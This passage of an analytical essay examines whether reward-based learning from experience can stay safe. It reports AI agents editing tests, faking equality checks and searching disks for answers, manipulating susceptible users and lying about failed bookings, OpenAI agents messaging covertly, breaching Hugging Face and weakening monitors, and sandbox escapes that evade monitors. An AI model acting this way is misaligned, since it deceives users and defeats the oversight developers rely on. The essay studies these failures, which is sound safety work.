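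Silver's remarks on DeepMind's podcast, which Byrnes quotes, don't close this gap. Silver described a system whose overall goal is human well-being and which understands people's signals of distress and happiness. As soon as its paperclip-making began to upset people, it would choose a different combination of measurements to pursue. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. The proposal is weak because it relies on signals of well-being to stand in for well-being itself. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for those signals could get more reward by changing or coercing the people who produce them.

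### Will the failures come early enough?

Most of the disagreement under Byrnes's post was about timing. One commenter argued that reward hacking makes an AI less capable as well as less safe. If a company rewards AI researchers for papers that look good, it will get papers that look good but whose ideas don't work. So companies might have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful. AlphaZero didn't face this problem because the rules of Go leave no way to win by cheating.

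Byrnes answered that a company could give its customers a reward button and tell them to press it only when they were sure they wouldn't regret it. If the task is to make a billion dollars, the customer can check the bank account and then wait a while before pressing the button. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. This method gives the agent few rewards, but Byrnes expects future algorithms to be able to learn from so few.

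Byrnes's button is very close to what Silver and Sutton call grounded human feedback, such as a rating of a cake from someone who has eaten it. So he accepts that such feedback would work well enough to sell a product, perhaps for a long time. But he thinks it would stop working once the agent could seize the button, and that it would fail for AI safety research because people can be sure of a result in that field and still be wrong.

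Another commenter argued on Silver's behalf that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and that developers will be able to work through it before AI can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. A third commenter pointed out that the danger depends largely on how capable AI is when the fixes stop working. If they fail early, developers will have to invest in safety, and if they fail very late, AI may already have helped to find better methods. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet make it safe.

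Byrnes's argument is hard to test because he predicts that corrections will succeed until a critical one fails, so a long record of successful fixes doesn't count against it. He allows for early warnings, such as an agent that gets caught trying to conceal dangerous behaviour. But he expects developers to train away the visible behaviour, believe they have solved the problem and carry on. That would also weaken the third premise, because people's concern would change the reward only enough to stop the behaviour they had noticed.

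Sutton replied to Byrnes on X that April. In his public talks, he has questioned whether people need this kind of control. At a 2023 panel, he called it an "unnecessary presumption" that letting AI choose its own goals would be catastrophic, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* He argued that people with different goals manage to find common ground and that AI agents might too. In the essay, by contrast, users steer the agent's goals.

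Byrnes offers the European conquest of the Americas as a counterexample. Europeans would have gained from trading with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking their property. One commenter added that trade beats conquest only when even the winner would lose a lot by fighting. Sutton's comparison works best between parties of roughly equal power, and he himself forecasts that AI will surpass people.

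### Limiting how far ahead the reward reaches

If planning ahead gives agents a reason to work around correction, developers could stop rewarding such planning. In early 2025, researchers at DeepMind, where Silver then worked, proposed a method for this called MONA, short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval".

Suppose Plan D takes two steps. On the first day, the assistant earns nothing while it persuades the user to send the tracker's data through an app that it can edit. On every later day it forges the readings and earns 1.06. With a discount of 0.9, the return on the first step is

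0.9 × 1.06 / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 9.5

Following Plan A every day returns only 0.83 / (1 − 0.9), or 8.3, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the fraud. MONA gives each step only its own immediate reward, plus a score from an overseer who judges whether the step seems wise in the long run. The forged readings then add nothing to the value of persuading the user, which earns 0 plus any approval, while a day of Plan A earns 0.83 plus any approval. The agent can still carry out a long plan if the overseer sees the point of each step.

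MONA doesn't prevent a fraud that takes only one step. If the assistant can already edit the readings, forging them raises its reward immediately. MONA also doesn't prevent clickbait, which is rewarded immediately too, unless the overseer disapproves strongly enough.

MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn that a step is valuable if only later results would show it. The overseer's approval is also a form of human prejudgement, which Silver and Sutton want to get away from. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton treat effective strategies that people don't understand as a benefit, while the MONA group, also at DeepMind, treats them as a hazard. He agrees with both, but he also finds MONA too limiting and suspects that general intelligence needs long-term goals.

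The restriction would limit an agent much more in some tasks than in others. A fitness assistant might lose little, because trainers already know which habits work. In research, even experts often can't tell which experiment will succeed, so the restriction would remove much of what experience was meant to add.

### Agents built from reward alone

Byrnes's pessimism applies mainly to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward. *Foom & Doom 2* explains that he sees language models differently because pretraining directly turns what a model observes into what it does. If the people in the training text are usually sincere when they are kind, the model tends to inherit sincere kindness. By contrast, when a reward-trained agent sees somebody queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing is a way to get ice cream but doesn't come to feel that queueing is right.

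Byrnes attributes about 99 per cent of a language model's competent behaviour to imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for a model's chance of writing a difficult proof: 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining, 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after RLVR. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and later training multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95 per cent of the improvement, which is a little below 99 but supports his general point. The pass@k results for contest maths also fit that point.

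He doesn't think this protection will last. In his account, RLHF can't distinguish a model that is kind from one that acts kind until it has an opportunity, because a rater sees the same answers from both. RLVR then selects whatever succeeds, which he expects to favour the second kind of model. Better verifiers would slow this down, but he doubts they could stop it. The critique therefore applies more strongly to language models as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. He doesn't measure how fast the balance shifts.

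Silver and Sutton's agents, which may begin with human data, fall between the two cases. Ineffable Intelligence's planned "superlearner" is the purest example of what worries Byrnes. Without pretraining, it would have no human text from which to learn kindness, so its designers would have to instill kindness through the reward.

Byrnes thinks a reward could probably make an agent care about others, because he believes the human brain also learns from reward, and most people do care about others. He suspects that a reward based only on behaviour can't do this. Such a reward treats an agent that does no harm the same as one that does harm without getting caught, which is how Plan D beats the honest plans. The reward might have to depend partly on what the agent is thinking. He is trying to work out how the brain does this and says he doesn't yet have an answer. Designers would also need a way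 to read an agent's thoughts, which Silver and Sutton don't expect to stay in human language.

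## What models do when test results or user approval are the reward

Verifiable rewards can prevent some kinds of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. A confident tone, for example, makes no difference to a program that compares a final number with the correct answer. Researchers often describe verifiable rewards as a way to avoid reward hacking, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *ReLaX* that an automatic check avoids the "subjective biases and reward hacking issues" of training on human preferences. But developers also use verifiable rewards to train coding agents, which work in an environment that may contain the tests, the answer or a way to reach them.

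Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on people noticing a bad reward and changing it. By late 2026, enough experiments and incidents had accumulated to check how quickly people notice and whether their changes remove the whole fault or only the visible part.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

When a program passes its tests, the result alone doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this doubt by having a language model alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that no honest solution could pass. Some alterations changed one expected result, so that a function whose correct answer was 2 had to return 3. Others added a second test that contradicted the first. The instructions told models to follow the written task description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the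 model had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the software-repair tasks with one changed result and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the short programming problems with one changed result. The repair tasks were more complex, but the models also had more tools for them, so complexity may not explain the whole gap.

Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others left the tests unchanged and passed them in other ways. Their code returned an object programmed to equal anything it was compared with, counted how many times a test had called the function so that it could change the answer, or recognised a test's input and returned the expected result. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 regularly used all of these methods, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

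More capable models generally had higher cheating rates. This could mean they were more inclined to cheat, or only that they were better at it, since failed attempts didn't count. The benchmark also tests finished models, so its results can't show what in their training made them cheat.

Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

| Change | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 fell from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems | On software repairs, it fell only from 66 to 54 per cent |
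| Hidden tests | Successful cheating almost disappeared | Models solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Tests that models can read but not edit | Models could no longer pass by editing tests | The other methods still worked |
| One submission instead of up to ten | The average fell from 38 to 33 per cent | Success on ordinary tasks fell from 83 to 80 per cent |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54 to 9 per cent, o3 from 49 to 12 | Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |

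The last result suggests that much of the cheating by OpenAI's models happened because they had no acceptable way to give up. But every remedy in the table changes the model's situation without changing its training. Hiding the tests stops cheats from succeeding, but it doesn't show that the model would behave differently if it found the tests again.

A developer could instead use a second model to detect cheating and penalise it during training. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on software repairs. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected one loses 1, and giving up earns 0. At 65 per cent detection, cheating earns −0.30 on average, so training discourages it, but at 42 per cent it earns +0.16, so training encourages it. In both cases, training favours the cheats that the monitor misses.

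### Searching for the answer

Models can also look for a ready-made solution. Developers usually build a software-repair task by copying a public project, reverting the copy to just before somebody fixed a bug, and asking the model to fix that bug. Hidden tests then determine the reward. Reverting a project doesn't necessarily delete its later versions, so the original fix may still be in the project's history.

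*Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes models exploiting such leaks. On one task, a model retrieved the fix from the project's history and applied it. In other cases, models copied working code from a leftover build folder or from a second copy of the source. The developers noticed this in early training and evaluation runs. They deleted the leaked history and spare copies, and protected the test files so that a model's edits to them couldn't affect its score.

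*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a more systematic clean-up. The developers added training examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning and returns to the task. They also had an agent attack the training environments and closed the gaps it found, repeating this until it found no more. This is a sensible precaution, but a policy that becomes more capable during training may find gaps that this one attacker missed.

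*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what models do when they can't look up the answer. Gui came across cheating by accident while reading transcripts of models attempting hard tasks. The study ran nine coding models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, three times each on 20 tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel. The models could read files but not change them. They had no internet access, and Gui had removed every later version from the project's history.

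Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix. Models typically began with an honest attempt and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. If they found nothing there, they looked for stored versions that the history no longer listed, then searched the rest of the disk. Some recognised that they were probably in a test and kept searching.

Such attempts were rare on easy problems. GRPO gives rare successes the most weight, so it reinforces cheating most on tasks that models can't yet solve, which might explain this pattern. If only one of eight attempts at a hard task passes, and it passes by copying the fix, training strongly reinforces the copying. If all eight attempts at an easy task pass, training reinforces none of them.

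Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. The leaks described in *Maco-RL* and *MiMo-V2.6* make that plausible, although Gui observed the models only after training. Gui's results may also include some legitimate work, since the most serious category includes looking up a computer's installed packages and one of the tasks was to repair a package's dependencies. But searching the disk for hidden tests is hard to explain as legitimate work, and cleaning up an environment evidently doesn't stop a trained model from searching it.

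### When the reward goes up and performance goes down

A successful reward hack looks like progress to a developer who watches only the reward. Verma describes a training run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For rewards with several parts, Verma recommends making the reward depend on correctness, so that a model can't make up for wrong answers by scoring well on the other parts.

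Another precaution is to keep a second, stricter evaluator that never affects training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design to study four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward on 1,461 programming tasks, and a strict one audits the results. If 60 out of 100 programs pass the leaky evaluator but only 35 pass the strict one, at least 25 passed only because of the leak. A developer with a strict evaluator would normally use it as the reward, but if it is too slow or expensive to run on every answer, the developer could still use it to audit a sample.

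In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack in its production coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This is meant to make the model treat hacking as permitted, so that it doesn't learn a more general habit of breaking rules.

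*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection from documents instead of instructions. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems. The tests for these problems were deliberately wrong, so that a model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by memorising the expected outputs. According to the paper's subtitle, the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Both approaches are meant to limit what else the model learns from hacking, not to stop the hacking itself.

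### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task is to exploit a particular weakness in a program. As proof, the agent must retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.

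METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

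OpenAI's technical report says that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. However, they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

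OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, so days of effort, including the attack, could not have improved their scores. They knew that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to looking for a solution.

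OpenAI later searched its training records and found cases in which similar behaviour had been rewarded. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. The agent found a weakness that gave it access to the original library, copied it and received a high reward. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and again succeeded. OpenAI says that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

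The agents' activity on the message board is also consistent with this. Unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

Still, the link to training is OpenAI's own reading of its records, and the company says only that the reinforced behaviour may have contributed. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. A desire for reward alone also doesn't explain all of it, because several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information that might help the others. METR describes a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

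Training rewards therefore probably explain the agents' persistence and readiness to cheat better than they explain the attack as a whole. Some of the behaviour looks more like goal misgeneralisation than reward hacking, because the agents carried habits from training into a situation where those habits brought no reward.

OpenAI was slow to understand the agents' activity. An agent left the first known message on 12 May, during training. A team inside the company saw some of the activity in late May, but the people who responded to a service failure in early July didn't know its significance. They closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. By 8 July, agents had set up another message board. A security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, led investigators to the activity, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the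 next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

The repairs in early July changed the software and not the models, so they removed only the visible form of the problem. OpenAI has since gone further by tightening the isolation of its test systems, expanding automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning, and beginning to use reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour in more of its training. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The effect is large, but like the July repairs, it comes from changing the model's situation. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though this is a generous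 test because the company had already studied the incident.

Investigators could work out the agents' motives because the agents wrote them down. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents in its dataset were interested in falsifying the records of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat could avoid the penalty by cheating without mentioning it.

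### Approval from simulated users

Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward relies on user feedback, so it matters what happens when a model learns directly from users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards replies the users liked and away from those they disliked, then collected new conversations.

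Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When users wanted support for a destructive habit, such as drug use, the model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel after all.

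At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour, which isn't realistic. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the conversations about harmful habits with a mix of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them were susceptible, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on user approval favours a model that harms only susceptible users. Suppose these users make up 2 per cent of the total and approve only of harmful replies, while everyone else approves only of good ones. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98 per cent approval, and one that harms everyone gets 2 per cent. A model that tells the groups apart and gives each the replies it approves of gets 100 per cent. The developer sees a two-point rise in user satisfaction. A reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36 per cent chance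 of seeing none with a susceptible user.

The experiment made these users fairly easy to identify, because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users don't come with such descriptions, though a long conversation history might reveal the same traits. The researchers also concede that the feedback was unrealistic in a setting where the model influenced whether users tried something harmful. The results are better evidence of what a model can learn from user approval than of how often a model would learn it in a real product.

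The attempted remedies did little to correct the harmful behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training hardly reduced it but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy was working. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped somewhat more, but in some cases the model learned subtler forms of manipulation that passed the filter. Neither remedy changed what the users rewarded. Tests for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement) often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the original.

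Williams and colleagues also let the trained models reason privately before replying. Some of the reasoning was openly strategic, but more often it justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Monitoring the reasoning would be less useful with a model like this than with OpenAI's agents, whose reasoning contained explicit plans to cheat.

### Training on live users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. OpenAI said that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. People noticed it within days, but it was unusually easy to see because the model flattered users so indiscriminately. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would have been much harder to catch.

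Cursor's Tab and Composer models keep learning from users after release. Tab suggests code as a programmer types and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. Cursor reported that one version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

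*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and checks each new version on standard tests before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours. In one comparison, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

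Composer also learned to hack its reward. To read a file or run a program, it has to issue a command in a particular format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a success earns 1, a failure loses 1 and a discarded example counts as 0, then attempting a task with a 30 per cent chance of success earns −0.4 on average, which is worse than issuing an invalid command. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures, so they never score better than an attempt.

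In the second, less obvious hack, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor couldn't penalise every question, because a question is often the right response to an unclear request. The company noticed the problem through its own monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised.

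Tab and Composer both learned to hold back when users were likely to reject their work. This improved Tab, because an unwanted suggestion is a distraction, but it was a fault in Composer, because users had asked for the work. The reward didn't distinguish between these cases, so somebody at Cursor had to decide which behaviour the company wanted.

Cursor's repairs are the best evidence here that people can correct a bad reward. Both repairs changed the incentive that had caused the behaviour, whereas the filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments blocked some of its results. But Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either hack lasted, and the account comes from the company that sells the product.

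Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people who need working code won't put up with a model that only appears to help. They describe each attempted hack as a kind of bug report. The argument is persuasive for faults users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. It is less persuasive for code that works today but contains a security flaw, since a user may keep the code and so reward the model for writing it.

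Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for several hours between responses. They think feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Such feedback would be closer to the grounded feedback that Silver and Sutton want, but an agent with a bad reward would also have longer to act on it before anybody objected.

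## Adaptation, slow physical feedback and unreadable reasoning

Silver and Sutton claim two more safety benefits for learning from experience, besides a reward that people can correct. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and learning from the physical world takes time, which may stop AI from improving itself too quickly. They also admit that agents that act alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in, and that agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand.

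### Working around a fault

A fixed system can become badly suited to its environment. Silver and Sutton give the examples of critical hardware failing, a pandemic changing how people live, and a discovery setting off rapid technological change. An agent that keeps learning has an advantage here because it could notice such a change and adjust. If a pandemic closes the gyms, a fitness assistant that can't learn will keep recommending them until someone updates it.

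The hardware example is less reassuring. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it moves, and moves 100 an hour. It loses 100 in reward if a jammed sensor stops it for an hour, and the same amount if a safety barrier stops it for an hour because people are working nearby. The robot therefore has the same incentive to get round both. A designer could add a penalty for crossing the barrier, but would then have to anticipate every restriction, and adaptation is supposed to help with whatever the designer didn't anticipate.

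Something similar has happened with software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents weakened safety monitoring during ordinary engineering work, one of them after a monitor had stalled. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a tendency to evade it. If they fail to understand, the agent with the stalled monitor met a faulty component and carried on with its task, which is roughly what Silver and Sutton hope for. These agents weren't learning as they worked, but an agent that was would earn reward for a workaround that finished the job unnoticed, and would become more likely to use it again.

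Pretraining should help here, because human text contains a lot about what alarms and barriers are for. It evidently didn't help OpenAI's agents enough. An agent without pretraining, like the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, would have to learn the purpose of a barrier from the consequences of ignoring it, and ignoring a barrier usually has no consequences until somebody gets hurt.

Silver and Sutton think an agent's ability to recognise human concern or distress and change its behaviour may matter even more. But an agent that recognises distress can learn either to stop the harm or to hide it, depending on its reward. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval learned to identify susceptible users and encouraged their harmful habits. A fixed system can't learn to stop or hide the harm, so it keeps causing distress until people complain, which makes the fault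 easier to find.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers usually test a model before they release it, and the tests are informative partly because people use the same model that was tested. If the model keeps learning, the results gradually go out of date. If each daily update has a one in a thousand chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance that at least one update does so within a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent.

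Cursor handles this by testing every new version of its coding model before release, which is practical when everybody uses the same model. If a million users each had a copy that learned from them every day, the developer would have to test a million new models daily.

Tests already miss a lot in models that don't change. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single questions and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Companies are also moving towards testing models throughout development instead of relying on a final check before launch.

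Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the sessions examined from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. This makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the models behaved better there.

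Developers of a continual learner would need to test the learning process as well as the model. They could run copies of an agent through several simulated months with users who reward flattery, or with tools that keep breaking, then examine how the copies had changed. Williams and colleagues' experiment was a small version of this. Such tests would reveal faults that a test on release day can't, although the simulated users would have to resemble real ones closely enough for the agent to learn the same behavior from them.

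### How much does physical time slow research?

Silver and Sutton use drug development as an example of slow feedback, since a new drug needs real-world trials however quickly AI designs it. They suggest that such delays "may provide a natural brake" on AI self-improvement.

How strong the brake is depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. If a fraction f of a project's time is waiting that AI can't shorten, and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

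1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the result varies when AI does the other work ten times faster:

| Project | Unavoidable waiting | Other work | New total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 8 years of trials | 2 years | 8.2 years | 1.2 times |
| AI experiment | 4 days of training | 10 days | 5 days | 2.8 times |
| Formal proof | 1 hour of checking | 30 days | about 3 days | 9.9 times |

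The essay's example is a poor one because AI can improve itself without new drugs. It needs better algorithms, software and training data, all of which researchers can test on computers. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would take roughly four days on a thousand processors. AI can also shorten some of the waiting. For example, Khatri and colleagues' curves let a researcher forecast the second half of a long training run from the first half and abandon a bad method early.

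The supply of computing power physically limits AI research. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published by OpenAI, Pachocki (2026) attributes progress mainly to greater computing power and adds that meaningful advances in algorithms tend to go with access to it. Increasing the supply requires manufacturing chips and building data centres. This limits research more than a four-day experiment suggests, though the limit weakens if AI finds ways to learn more from the same computing power.

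By late 2026, people at the leading companies expected AI to speed up AI research soon, though they disagreed about how soon. In September, OpenAI judged that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, fell short of the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development.

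In November, thezvi's *AI #193* quoted a warning from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The statement is weak evidence by itself, because such filings list whatever might go wrong and this risk also advertises the company's product.

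Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of RLHF who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made a similar forecast in lectures that month. He predicted much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has automated mathematics (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

A sceptic should question the comparison with mathematics, because a program can check a formal proof but not whether a research direction is worth a month of computing. Pachocki himself says that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, that OpenAI's largest training runs sometimes surprise the people running them, and that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable. OpenAI also attributed only a small part of its faster pretraining progress in 2026 to help from AI. So AI research will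 probably speed up less than mathematics did. But most of the reasons for expecting this concern judgement and computing, and have little to do with physical experiments of the kind Silver and Sutton describe.

Silver's company also plans to avoid slow physical feedback by training its agent in a simulation, which Huang and Lin describe as "a world built to teach it". A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time, with a thousand copies of the agent, would supply a million years of experience in a year. Huang and Lin imagine such a machine deriving the laws of physics from first principles, but a simulator contains only the laws its programmers put there. The agent would still need slow experiments to find out where those laws were wrong. The general skills that would make it hard to control, planning and persuasion, might need much less checking of that kind.

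Slow feedback isn't purely a safety benefit, because it delays corrections to the agent's reward as well as the agent's improvement. If a treatment's side effects take two years to appear, the agent will have been running for two years before anyone can correct its reward.

### Fewer chances to step in

Someone using a chatbot normally reads each answer before acting on it, but an agent that works overnight may take hundreds of actions before its user sees any of them. Silver and Sutton say such agents therefore require a high level of trust.

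Developers can create more chances to intervene by using another model to monitor the agent and stop it or alert a person. Harmful plans with many steps give the monitor more chances to detect them. A monitor with a 10 per cent chance of detecting any one harmful step will catch a plan with twenty such steps about 88 per cent of the time, if its misses are independent. They may not be, because a monitor that misses one harmful step may miss the next for the same reason. The monitor also has to detect the plan before its last step to prevent the harm.

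Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, are consistent with this. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, describes models that tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

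Mythos's 45 per cent comes from a pre-release version that AISI tested with its safeguards off. The figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, scored 32 per cent on the same measure. The rise since earlier models is still large. The monitor was weakest at catching harm that takes little effort.

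Monitoring also has to cover everything the agent starts. Nothing automatically stopped either of the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring, and the company has found several other cases of an agent launching a new, unmonitored workload. OpenAI now plans to automatically shut down any workload that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Silver and Sutton expect agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language, and they acknowledge in one sentence that this may make AI harder to interpret. Three months later, more than forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere explained why this could matter greatly for safety. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), argued that written reasoning gives developers an unusual opportunity to see what a model intends,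 and that they could easily lose it.

The opportunity comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. When a transformer produces a token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers. It can return to an earlier layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads. If each of a network's 100 layers can do at most one step of a calculation, 1,000 consecutive steps need at least ten passes, and the model has to carry its progress between passes in its chain of thought. Pretraining on human text makes the model likely to use words there with their usual meanings.

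Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between two reasons a model might reason in writing. If a task is hard enough, the model has to write out its reasoning, which gives a monitor something to read. On easier tasks it may do so only because it tends to, and that tendency can change. Even on hard tasks, the harmful part of the reasoning might be short enough for the model to leave out.

They list several ways in which developers could make the chain of thought less informative:

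- More reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards whatever reasoning leads to the right answer, whether or not people can read it. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case.
- Rewarding reasoning that looks good can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good.
- Training only the final answers can have a similar effect, because the same network writes both the answers and the reasoning.
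- New architectures could let a model do long calculations without writing anything down.

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They didn't want developers to protect readability in every case, since some ways of supervising reasoning might make models safer overall.

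### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had used one of those new architectures in Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, explains the technique, called recurrent depth. The network feeds the output of a block of layers back into that block several times before it writes a token. If a 100-layer network runs a 20-layer block five times instead of once, a calculation can pass through 180 layers without producing any text. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing, so other companies have a strong reason to copy them.

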